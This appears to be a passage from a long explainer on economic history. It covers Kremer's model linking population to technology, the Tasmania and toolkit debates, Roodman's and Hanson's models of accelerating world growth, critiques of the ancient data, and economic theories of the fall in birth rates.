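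| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007* | 0 | 0 | not given |

*From Kremer's text; his table has ten times this area, which would not change the order.

In 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars. Australians and Tasmanians both lived by hunting and gathering, but Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

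Four regions can be ranked by technology in 24 ways, only one of which matches their order by land area. If land area had nothing to do with technology and every ranking were equally likely, the chance of a match would be 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island makes five regions and 120 rankings, so the chance falls to 1 in 120. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the match doesn't show whether the cause is population or something else that larger landmasses have more of.

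Kremer goes on to predict the densities themselves. In the simple model, density after t years is

density = 1 / (1/d₀ − k · t · land area)

Here d₀ is the starting density, which he sets at 0.031 people per km² everywhere, and k is the increase in the growth rate for each extra person. He chooses k so that the Old World reaches its actual density after 11,500 years. The term 1/d₀ is about 32.5, and by 1500 the amount subtracted from it for the Old World is about 32.3. The difference is close to zero, so density is 158 times its starting value. In the Americas, with less than half the land, the amount subtracted is only 14.8, and density has not doubled. The predicted density is 0.056 people per km², but the actual density was 0.36, more than six times as high.

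His figure of 14 million people in the Americas is at the low end of the estimates, and a higher one would increase the prediction error. The value of k is also too large, since it corresponds to a slope of 3.35 in the units of the regression, more than six times the 0.524 that he found there. If he starts with 10 million people worldwide instead of 4 million and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2. The test is imprecise because its result depends so much on a guess about 10,000 BCE. The model does get one qualitative feature right: density barely rose in Australia or Tasmania, despite a hundredfold difference in land area between them.

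### Crops, climate and a different comparison

The regions differed in more than size. Birchenall follows the geographer Jared Diamond in arguing that Eurasia had better geography and far more plants and animals that people could domesticate. That alone could have put it ahead of the Americas and Australia. Ashraf and Galor find that the number of such species predicts when farming began and, through it, population density in 1500, which supports part of this argument. Land quality and climate also matter. More than half of Australia gets less than 30 centimetres of rain a year, while most of Tasmania is fairly hospitable, so Australia's advantage over Tasmania in usable land was smaller than its advantage in total area.

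Birchenall therefore compares two regions with similar geography, sub-Saharan Africa and the Americas. Both stretch from north to south across the equator and had few plants and animals suitable for farming, and the Sahara partly isolated sub-Saharan Africa, especially after 4000 BCE. Africa had more people after farming began, and its population grew faster. Yet it did not pull ahead of the Americas. Teotihuacan, in Mexico, was among the ten largest cities in the world in the year 400, whereas there were no large cities south of the Sahara when Europeans arrived.

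He makes a similar argument about the time before farming. Genetic diversity builds up faster in large populations, and people in Africa are more genetically diverse than people anywhere else. One estimate he cites, adjusted for migration, puts 73% of the world's people in Africa at that time, but farming began later there than in the other regions where people invented it. This evidence is less direct, because diversity also increases the longer a population has existed, and modern humans have lived in Africa the longest. The comparison of cities also has a weakness, since a society can have good technology without building large cities. Even so, Africa is a counterexample to the simple claim that the most populous region innovates fastest, and Kremer avoids it only by counting Africa as part of the Old World.

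### Did Tasmania lose technology?

Tasmania has become the best-known case because its people seem to have lost techniques they once had. Kremer notes that they once made bone tools and later stopped, and suggests that a very small population might forget techniques faster than it invents them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this idea into a model in 2004. In his model, each young person copies the most skilled adult but usually does slightly worse. In a large group, a few learners will by luck equal or surpass their teacher, and the next generation can copy them, but a small group may have no such learners, so its average skill declines over generations.

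Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the facts. Bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up, probably about 4,000 years ago. Making one takes little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making things that are harder to make, including woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. If the population had become too small to keep up difficult skills, it should have lost these harder ones first.

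Vaesen and colleagues cite several field studies which found that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. When they simulate this kind of learning in the model, the link between population and skill disappears. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply that the critics misunderstand the work and ignore much of the evidence.

The objection about bone points seems strong, and it leaves little reason to cite Tasmania as proof that small populations lose technology. But Kremer's ranking requires only that technology advanced more slowly in Tasmania than on the mainland, which could be true even if Tasmanians never forgot anything important.

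### Population and toolkits

With more than five societies to compare, researchers can control for other causes. They count the types of tools that a society uses to get food, or the number of parts in those tools, and check whether larger societies have more. All of these studies test whether larger populations produce more ideas.

The main difficulty is contact between societies, because a village that trades with its neighbours can also use their ideas. Kline and Boyd, in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, reduce this problem by studying ten island groups, where the sea makes populations easier to count and contact easier to judge. They compare only fishing gear and similar tools, since all the islands have much the same marine life. Around the time of early European contact, islands with fewer people had simpler gear. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does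 Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, uses data on Oceania, Tasmania and the Arctic and reaches the opposite conclusion.

In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard and colleagues found a similar effect in 40 small farming and herding societies. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of their parts. The risk of food running out, the main rival explanation, made no significant difference.

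Vaesen, Collard and colleagues count eight studies up to 2016 that compare population with at least one other possible cause. Two support an effect of population, and six do not. In four of those six, toolkits were related only to environmental risk, perhaps because people at greater risk of starving need more specialised equipment.

The critics also doubt the two positive results, because larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time canoe builder can learn harder techniques than someone who has to do everything. This is a fair objection to Henrich's copying model but not to the growth models, where specialisation is one way a larger population could produce more ideas per person.

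The results may also depend on how people get their food. The 2023 article *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* notes suggestions that population predicts toolkits better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers. If so, the effect would be strongest after farming began, which is the period that matters most for the growth models because nearly all population growth happened then.

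An experiment with paper planes suggests one reason why a larger population might not lead to better technology. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants built planes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants. Those who learned from more people had access to better designs, but only the planes of those who learned from one person flew further over successive rounds, possibly because the others had too many designs to keep in mind. A short experiment with a few people can't show what happens among thousands over centuries, but it does show that people with access to better designs don't always make use of them.

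### The order of events in Colombia

Archaeologists can also check whether population growth or new technology came first. Fajardo, Riris and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability*, use the number of radiocarbon dates from Colombia as a rough measure of human activity. They find that the growth rate of this measure rose about thirteenfold at some point between roughly 1860 and 1380 BCE.

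People in Colombia were managing food plants by about 9750 BCE and making pottery by about 4800 BCE, thousands of years before this change. The earliest goldwork dates from about 1590 BCE and the earliest raised fields, which keep crops above floodwater, from about 1310 BCE. Fajardo and colleagues conclude that new technologies appear in clusters once enough people are exchanging ideas in stable conditions, not in response to hardship. This would support the view that having more people leads to new ideas.

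The dates allow other explanations. Raised fields produce more food, so they may have contributed to the growth in population, which would mean that causation ran from ideas to population. Knowledge of metalworking probably came from the Andes further south, where people were hammering gold several centuries earlier. Two technologies in one country are also very little evidence of a cluster.

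## Whether world output shows smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Kremer's regressions rule out a constant growth rate throughout history, but the rate could have risen in more than one way. It may have risen gradually as the world economy got larger, with many ups and downs. Or it may have stayed low for thousands of years at a time and jumped twice, when people took up farming and when they industrialised. Economists have fitted both patterns to estimates of world output, and both fits depend on ancient figures that are partly guesses.

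### Growth with random shocks

Roodman wrote the most careful version of the gradual account in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, with data that end in 2019. Leaving out some technical detail, his model of world output, Y, is

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the growth law. The second, δ, is a constant rate of gain or loss, normally negative because of wear and forgetting. The shocks stand for plagues, wars, good harvests and lucky inventions.

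A shock in this model also changes later growth. If an epidemic cuts output by 10% and B = 0.55, the first term falls by about 6%, so the economy grows more slowly and reaches every later stage late. Kremer's method adds a separate error to each period and leaves out this effect. Roodman compared the methods by generating artificial histories with a known B and estimating B from each. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with Kremer's.

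He fits the model by calculating how likely each observed level of output is given the previous one, then choosing the parameters that make the whole sequence most probable. "Explosion" in the table means that output reaches infinity.

| Series | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
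| Output from one million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| Output from one million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE | every ten years | about 0.5 | 2175 |

He prefers ten-yearly data because short booms and recoveries in annual figures can hide the long-run tendency to accelerate. He starts in 10,000 BCE partly because people developed language only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and ideas probably spread much more slowly before that. The later date for population reflects the worldwide fall in birth rates.

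In his multi-input model, a B of 0.55 corresponds to a φ (the effect of past discoveries on new ones) of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. This is far above the −3 he derives from recent American data, so ideas may have become harder to find only recently.

The 95% confidence range for the median year of explosion is 2031 to 2063, assuming the model is right. In the model, the chance that output never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10^69. The timing depends much more on luck if the simulation starts in 10,000 BCE. Of Roodman's twenty simulated histories, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not exploded by 5000 CE.

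In the version of the model that starts a million years ago, output has a 97.8% chance of never taking off, which would make human civilisation a fluke. It may have been one, since only people in a history where output took off could study it. But Roodman also says the model is surely incomplete, and a model with one variable cannot represent a population that settles at the level its technology can feed.

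### Too slow for the nineteenth century, too fast since 1960

Roodman tests the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and simulating what comes next. If the model is right, the actual observations should be spread evenly across the simulated outcomes, with a tenth of them falling in the lowest tenth and so on. A high observation should not make the next one more likely to be high.

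World output in 1820 was $741 billion in 1990 dollars, higher than in about 95% of the simulations that start from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years already include the growth up to 1820 and 1870, respectively. Since 1960, output has been lower than the model predicts, and the four observations since 1990 are especially low.

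The versions with annual data fail the formal tests for even spread and independence. The preferred version passes the test for even spread, but Roodman warns that it may pass only because it has fewer observations. It still shows a run of high values followed by a run of low ones. A jump in growth followed by a long period of steady growth would produce this pattern.

The forecast for 2047 also starts from too high a growth rate. The model uses only the level of output in 2019, not how quickly output was growing. With B = 0.55, the formula for the date of a singularity gives an explosion 28 years away only if growth starts at about 6.5% a year. Actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. Starting from that rate would move the explosion to the late 2060s.

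If shocks are ignored, Roodman's fitted curve implies that world output should rise by about 68% between 2019 and 2026, when it should be growing by more than 8% a year. The curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times the 2019 level. Actual output shrank in 2020, during the pandemic, and has since grown much more slowly than the curve implies. Even if output had kept growing at its 2000–2019 average rate, it would be only 29% higher in 2026 than in 2019.

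The forecast date had already been getting later. With data only through 2000, the median forecast year for the explosion is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moves it to 2047, 16 years later.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He treats the singularity as a sign that the model leaves out something that matters when growth is very fast, such as the time new ideas take to spread, changes in how much people invest, or the economy's need for energy and natural resources. In one simulation with several inputs, he lets natural resources renew slowly while production uses them up. Output takes off about a thousand years earlier than with fixed resources, then collapses when they run out. The simulation shows that accelerating growth can end in a crash as well as in a plateau, though the people in it never respond to the shortage.

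### Hanson's three growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models the jumps by adding exponential curves together. Suppose someone has 1,000 pounds in an account that pays 1% a year and 1 pound in another that pays 10%. The total grows at little more than 1% for decades, because the second account is too small to matter. After about 81 years the balances are equal, and before long the total is growing at close to 10%, even though neither interest rate has changed. Similarly, farming could have grown quickly for thousands of years before it was large enough to affect world growth.

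Hanson fits such curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years by minimising the squared errors in logarithms. A sum of four exponentials fits well, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious meaning. It seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a simple sum allows. He therefore tries a second version with three modes, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

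total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the ordinary sum. A larger value makes the change sharper, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. He estimates a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. His explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better farming methods.

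| Mode | Doubling time, four curves | Largest from | Doubling time, three modes | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

To project the next mode, Hanson assumes it will differ from industry about as much as earlier modes differed from each other. He counts the growth of animal brains, which doubled in maximum size about every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. In the three-mode version, each doubling time was then about 150 to 240 times shorter than the last. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. With the four curves, the same method gives a doubling time of about 18 days to 4 years.

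The date of the next growth mode is even less certain. If each mode adds about as many doublings to world output as hunting and farming did, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075, and using the brain mode instead gives 2072 or 2120. In the December 2000 version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and three past changes, one of them in the size of animal brains, can hardly support a stronger claim.

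Hanson also tests the models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four curves predict that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold increase in his data. The three-mode version, which he prefers, predicts only a 22-fold increase and puts the change to industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

Growth since 2000 provides another test. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson, 2004) still described the world economy as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. In the three-mode version, the old and new modes are equal in 2020, so growth should then be halfway between their rates, or about 5.5% a year. Subtracting the allowance for better products in Hanson's data, perhaps 0.7 points a year, leaves 4.8%. Actual growth was 3.7%, so his preferred model overpredicted growth, as Roodman's did, but by less.

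The two accounts are also closer in theory than they seem. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy offers more chances to discover one. In either case, growth still depends on scale, but it speeds up in steps.

### How the ancient figures were made

Kremer and Roodman both use population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Historians build such estimates from the few surviving censuses and from the number of people that a given way of farming could feed. Published figures for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is limited evidence of their accuracy because authors have copied and adjusted each other's numbers.

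Roodman takes error ranges from HYDE, a database that climate researchers use. The ranges are ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. HYDE's compilers do not say how likely the true figure is to fall within them. Roodman gives the oldest observations about a third as much weight as the modern ones.

The figures for earlier dates are less reliable. Kremer and Roodman use three estimates that Edward Deevey published in 1960, starting with 125,000 people a million years ago. Hanson calls them forty-year-old speculations and replaces them with newer ones, including half a million people for the period between one million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that this figure probably contains an arithmetical error. Kenneth Weiss, who calculated it, multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which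 gives almost 10 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed he had made a mistake. Hanson's other replacement comes from genetic evidence, which measures the number of people who left descendants rather than everyone alive at the time.

An output series also requires income per person, which the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and later dates. Roodman assumes a subsistence income for 10,000 BCE and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming income moved in line with population. As a result, income in his series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death because the population had fallen.

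The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson uses, inferred income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long applied this relation to Kremer's growth rates back to one million BCE. Roodman objects that the relation comes from a period when people were escaping the Malthusian economy, and may not hold for people still living in one. The relation also fits Maddison's later figures poorly.

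| Year | Income per person, Maddison | Income per person, De Long's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $467 | $404 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 |
| 1500 | $566 | $512 |

De Long then multiplies growth between 1800 and 2000 by four, because ordinary statistics miss much of the improvement in the quality and variety of goods. Roodman replies that goods also improved between 800 and 1800. Adjusting only the last two centuries makes modern growth look more exceptional than it was.

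Before 1500, an output series is little more than a population series multiplied by a guess at income per person, so it cannot independently confirm what Kremer found for population.

Roodman tests how much these problems affect his estimates. If he lowers every figure in line with its error range, so that the oldest fall by 63% and the newest by 1%, B is 0.49 and the median explosion year is 2050. If he raises them in the same way, B is 0.62 and the median is 2043. When both series end in 2000, switching to De Long's lowers B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moves the median from 2031 to 2022, which has passed without an explosion.

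The estimate of B therefore doesn't depend much on the overall level of the ancient figures. But these checks move all the old figures up or down together, so they don't test what happens if one important figure is wrong and its neighbours are right. That is the kind of error that matters for deciding whether growth sped up between two particular dates.

### Was growth already accelerating before 1500?

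Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the acceleration of world output may not have been smooth. He accepts that growth rose greatly in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. He thinks a single transition explains the evidence at least as well as smooth acceleration does.

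He argues, in part, that the data are bad. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book. Even taken at face value, the figures do not clearly show acceleration. When he fits the growth law to population up to 1700, the confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with exponential growth (B = 0). B becomes clearly positive only when he extends the data to around 1750. Giving longer periods more weight makes B positive for most of history, but mainly because of the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

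The older acceleration is sensitive to the population estimate for the year 1. In Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500. If 230 million people had been alive in the year 1, rather than Kremer's 170 million, the growth rate would have been the same in both periods. This correction of about 36% is less than half the stated margin of error.

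Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong value. Garfinkel had tested for growth proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1, but growth accelerates with any positive B, including Roodman's own 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. His interval, from −0.2 to 0.5, excludes 1 but includes both steady growth and quite strong acceleration, so the data up to 1700 are consistent with either.

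Garfinkel also looks at evidence that doesn't come from the same atlas: counts of radiocarbon dates, as in the Colombian study. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material. In several regions the counts rise quickly within a particular millennium rather than accelerating steadily, and archaeologists usually link the rise to the start of intensive farming. Archaeologists working with about 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado found that hunter-gatherers there had grown in number as fast over the long run as early farming peoples, which would be hard to reconcile with either Hanson's account or Kremer's.

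The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who debated the essay with Garfinkel, was not persuaded by the radiocarbon evidence. The bursts come at different dates in different regions, and a process that accelerates gradually but with large random shocks would also produce them. When people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind, so the number of dated objects can rise without a rise in population. Neither Christiano nor Garfinkel was sure whether archaeologists identify "intensive farming" independently or partly by the growth that follows it. Garfinkel put the probability that the radiocarbon data are practically uninformative on this question at about one in three.

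### Counting parameters

Christiano agreed that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but he argued that dropping them removes evidence against gradual acceleration as well as evidence for it, since they show slower growth than the gradual account would suggest. The remaining evidence fits gradual acceleration, with very slow growth before farming, faster growth after it, and clear acceleration since 1500, where the data are better.

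His main argument is that much of the better fit of Hanson's models could come from their extra parameters, the numbers that a modeller can adjust to fit the data. Hanson reports an average error of under 2% for his models and 10% for the best growth-law curve. But each of his models has eight parameters, a starting level and a growth rate for every curve or the equivalent, while the growth law without shocks has at most three. A model with more parameters will usually fit better even if it is wrong.

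More parameters also make any particular version of the jump model less likely in advance. Someone who thinks jumps and gradual acceleration are equally plausible still has to divide the probability of jumps among all possible dates, sizes and growth rates. Christiano thinks people take the three modes seriously mainly because they already think of farming and industry as revolutions, and that this folk history is no more reliable than the population figures Garfinkel rejects.

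Garfinkel responds that historians have reasons beyond the growth figures for seeing separate eras. Unlike people who move around all year, farmers can accumulate ploughs and draught animals. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and muscles, goods travelled only as fast as wind or animals could carry them, and hardly anyone did organised research. Much premodern growth may also have come from clearing land and spreading existing crops, which need little invention. He therefore finds it easy to believe that each kind of economy had its own maximum growth rate, with growth varying irregularly below it.

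Christiano thinks a long list of differences weakens the case for a jump. If ten things affect growth and each changes at its own time, their combined effect changes gradually. A jump requires most of them to change together. Garfinkel replies that the changes may have caused each other, and cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England. In that account, expanding trade raised wages, high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and the machines kept growth going. Around the same time, potatoes and maize from the Americas increased the Old World's food supply. This could happen only once, so population growth after 1500 is a poor guide to any underlying trend.

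Two analyses by the research group AI Impacts show that the same kind of data can easily support either side. In *Historical economic growth trends*, each doubling of the world economy goes with growth 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75. Separate periods give singularities that are not very far apart: between 1700 and 2000 from the data for 0 to 500 CE, around 2100 from the data for 500 to 1000, and in the late twentieth century from the data for 1300 to 1950. These results look like a single trend. But AI Impacts also notes that output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, which looks like a jump.

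The data therefore show only that growth was much faster after 1800 than in any earlier era, and that it was faster with farming than in the hundreds of thousands of years before. Whether growth sped up between the first farmers and 1500 is unknown, and Christiano and Garfinkel largely agree on this. They still disagree about whether smooth acceleration or a few jumps is more plausible before looking at the data, and better curve-fitting will not settle that.

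### What a history of jumps implies for the future

Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than Kremer's account suggests. If the industrial revolution was a one-off transition, there is no trend to extend. Roodman, who finds jumps quite plausible, replied that a history of jumps doesn't imply a calmer future. Hanson projects a jump to an economy that doubles in weeks, and repeating his reasoning would put another jump within days of that one. Roodman also gives real weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past. He has not seen a simple theory of why they happen, and without one there is little basis for saying whether another will come.

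Christiano's reading of history is "maybe, maybe not". He thinks this still matters, because many people assume that growth will stay about as it has been in their lifetimes, and a record with such large changes gives them little reason for confidence. He would look at which technologies people are developing rather than extend a curve.

The best-measured part of the series shows growth slowing rather than accelerating. A critic whose argument appears in *Hyperbolic growth* notes that world output grew by around 6% in 1965 and has since doubled three times, while growth has fallen to about 3.5%. With B = 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, to about 19%. Starting from a single fast year exaggerates the gap, but a more typical year would still leave a large one.

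Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that the current one may be a century-long pause. Unlike the fourteenth-century slowdown, though, it comes partly from smaller families.

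## Why rising incomes came to lower birth rates

Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about 2.2 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. The world became much richer over the same period. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while incomes kept rising. In a Malthusian economy, higher incomes would be expected to raise both birth rates and population growth.

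### When population can no longer keep up

In his fuller model, Kremer makes population growth a function, n(y), of income per person, y. Population growth is negative at very low incomes, because many people die, and reaches zero at income ȳ. It peaks at a higher income, y*, and falls as income rises further.

On a fixed amount of land, better technology raises income and extra people lower it:

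growth rate of y = growth rate of technology − (1−α) · n(y)

The table continues the earlier example, in which population has to grow three times as fast as technology to hold income constant, and caps population growth at 2% a year.

| Population | Growth of technology | Population growth that would hold income constant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 billion | 0.5% | 1.5% |
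| 6.7 billion | 0.67% | 2% |
| 8 billion | 0.8% | 2.4% (impossible) |

Below the peak of the curve, population grows faster only if people are richer, so growth of 0.3% requires a higher income than growth of 0.03%. If income is below the level at which population keeps pace with technology, population lags behind and income rises. If income is above that level, population outgrows technology and income falls. Income therefore tracks this level, which rises slowly as the population gets larger.

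In this example the target reaches y* at 6.7 billion people. Above that population, no income produces enough population growth to absorb the gains from technology. With 8 billion people, income rises by 0.13% a year even when population grows at its maximum rate. Income then rises past y*, where population growth slows and absorbs less of the gain from technology, so income grows faster still.

Kremer uses a phase diagram to show that this happens more generally. The diagram has population on the horizontal axis and income on the vertical axis. Population is constant along a horizontal line at ȳ, grows above it and shrinks below it. Income is constant along a second curve, which starts on the vertical axis at ȳ and is above the horizontal line everywhere else. In the simple model, this curve runs to the right until income reaches y*, then bends back to the left. To the right of the curve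 there are enough inventors for income to rise, and to the left there are too few.

Every economy ends up above the horizontal line and to the right of the curve, where population and income both rise. A small, rich population with plenty of land grows faster than technology improves, so its income falls until the economy crosses the curve. A very poor population shrinks until the survivors have enough land to support themselves. Income can't settle at a level where population is still growing, because the extra people would improve technology fast enough to raise income again. This last step requires the returns to research, r, to exceed land's share, ℓ, which Kremer assumes.

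The diagram explains why income gets past the peak, but Kremer assumes the peak itself. He bases it on surveys which found that population growth rose with income through most of history and that, more recently, births have fallen as income has risen. If population growth levelled off at 2% instead of falling, people in his model would still become richer, but the population would keep growing at 2% a year. The escape from Malthusian incomes and the fall in births therefore need separate explanations.

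### What makes children more expensive

Raising children takes time, and time is worth more when wages are high. Suppose a child takes 1,000 hours of a mother's time in a year. Her family loses 5,000 pounds in wages if she earns 5 pounds an hour, and 20,000 pounds if she earns 20. But the higher wage also gives the family more income for each hour she works, so it doesn't automatically lead to fewer children.

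Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, separates three effects of a higher wage. It makes parents richer, so they can afford more children. It also means they give up more goods for each hour they spend with their children. Finally, it reduces the share of working time they need to earn a bare living. This last effect is large for poor people and almost disappears for rich ones. If parents are willing enough to substitute other goods for children, births first rise and later fall as wages grow.

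The effect of higher wages on births also depends on who earns them. Where mothers do most of the childcare, a rise in men's wages makes a family richer without making children more expensive. A rise in women's wages also makes the family richer, but it makes children more expensive because mothers give up more pay for each hour they spend on childcare. Economists who emphasise this point expect births to fall when women's pay catches up with men's, even if average income hardly changes.

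Children may also have become less useful to their parents. In *Toward a Restatement of Demographic Transition Theory* (1976), the demographer John Caldwell argued that wealth flows from children to parents in poor societies and from parents to children in rich ones. A child who works on the farm from the age of eight and later supports two elderly parents is more useful to them economically than one who is at school until 18.

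### The choice between more children and more schooling

The best-known explanation combines these costs with the value of education. Galor and Weil present it in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997, revised 1999, published 2000). Their model belongs to unified growth theory, in which economists try to explain Malthusian stagnation, the industrial revolution and the demographic transition with a single set of equations.

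In a slightly simplified notation, parents choose their consumption c, their number of children n and each child's schooling e to maximise

c^(1−γ) · (n · h)^γ

Here h is what each child will be able to earn, and γ is the weight that parents put on their children's total earnings. A child takes up a fraction q of the parents' time, plus k for each unit of schooling. If z is what the parents could earn by working all the time, their consumption is

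c = z · (1 − n · (q + k·e))

Parents also need to consume at least a subsistence amount, c̃. In the solution, they spend a share γ of their time on children if they are rich enough, and 1 − c̃/z if they have to work longer to reach subsistence. The number of children is that share divided by the time each child takes, q + k·e.

Suppose γ is 30%, a child without schooling takes 10% of a couple's time and schooling adds another 5%.

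| Situation | Needed for subsistence | Time for children | Time per child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, no schooling | 80% of potential income | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Income 10% higher | 73% | 27% | 10% | 2.7 |
| Income at least 14% higher | 70% or less | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Same income, with schooling | 70% or less | 30% | 15% | 2 |

The first three rows are Malthusian, because extra income lets parents spend more time on children. Once income has risen by more than 14%, it no longer affects the number of children. The fall from three children to two comes entirely from schooling. Parents choose schooling if it raises a child's earnings by a larger percentage than it raises the time the child takes. In this example, an educated child must earn at least 50% more than an uneducated one.

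Faster technical change affects parents' choice between having more children and educating them better. Higher wages don't, because they raise the value of the parents' time and of the child's future work by the same proportion. Galor and Weil take the idea about technical change from the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn everything they need by watching their parents if farming methods have not changed for generations. But when new seeds and machines arrive every few years, what the parents know goes out of date, and a child who can read and judge new methods has an advantage. Galor and Weil cite studies from India which found that new crops during the green revolution raised the return to schooling and that more children then went to school.

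Technology in the model improves faster when the population is larger and better educated. When the population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile, so parents choose none, and population growth absorbs the gains from progress. As the population grows, progress speeds up, and at some population size it becomes fast enough for parents to start educating their children. Educated children speed up progress further, which makes schooling more valuable for the next generation, so the economy leaves stagnation without any outside shock.

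Births rise before they fall because faster progress makes poor parents richer, which leads to more children, but also makes schooling more valuable, which leads to fewer. The income effect is stronger until parents are comfortably above subsistence, when it disappears. European growth followed roughly this sequence. Population growth accounted for two-thirds of the growth in Western Europe's output between 1500 and 1820, about 40% between 1820 and 1870, and only 20% between 1929 and 1990.

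A crucial assumption is that the return to schooling depends on how fast technology is changing, not how advanced it is. If advanced technology raised the return even when it wasn't changing, education would eventually take off even with a constant population, so population size would no longer explain the timing. Galor and Weil object to this alternative because it requires technology to have favoured skilled workers throughout history, whereas parts of the industrial revolution favoured unskilled ones.

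They also say the model does not fit countries developing today. These countries can import technology, so their own population size matters little, and imported medicine has cut death rates at incomes where Europeans still died young. As a result, some of their populations have grown much faster than Europe's ever did.

### Other ways out of the Malthusian economy

Jones's model does not include schooling. The birth rate depends on the time it takes to raise children, the death rate falls as consumption rises, and population growth is the difference between the two. He fits the resulting curve to six data points, in 1990 dollars.

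| Income per person | Population growth assumed or observed | Fitted growth |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0 (guess) | −0.05% |
| $948 | 0.82% | 1.05% |
| $2,792 | 2.02% | 1.79% |
| $4,533 | 1.81% | 1.81% |
| $20,000 | 0.7% (rough guess) | 0.77% |
| $50,000 | 0 (guess) | −0.04% |

The fit is close, but nearly all of the falling part of the curve depends on two guesses. The fit shows that the cost of time could produce the demographic transition, but it is not evidence that it did.

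As before, whether people escape Malthusian incomes depends on whether r exceeds ℓ. Jones sets λ at 3/4, φ at 1/2 and land's share at one-third, so r is 1.5, well above ℓ.

Jones starts the simulation in 25,000 BCE with 3.34 million people. If inventors always receive 0.5% of output, the model produces thousands of years of almost constant income followed by a rapid take-off, but its population is higher than the historical figures. To match those figures exactly, Jones lets the inventors' share vary, and he interprets it as a measure of property rights and other institutions that reward invention. He also lets productivity drop temporarily when population stagnated or fell. In the fourteenth century, for example, the economy has to run at 68% of its potential.

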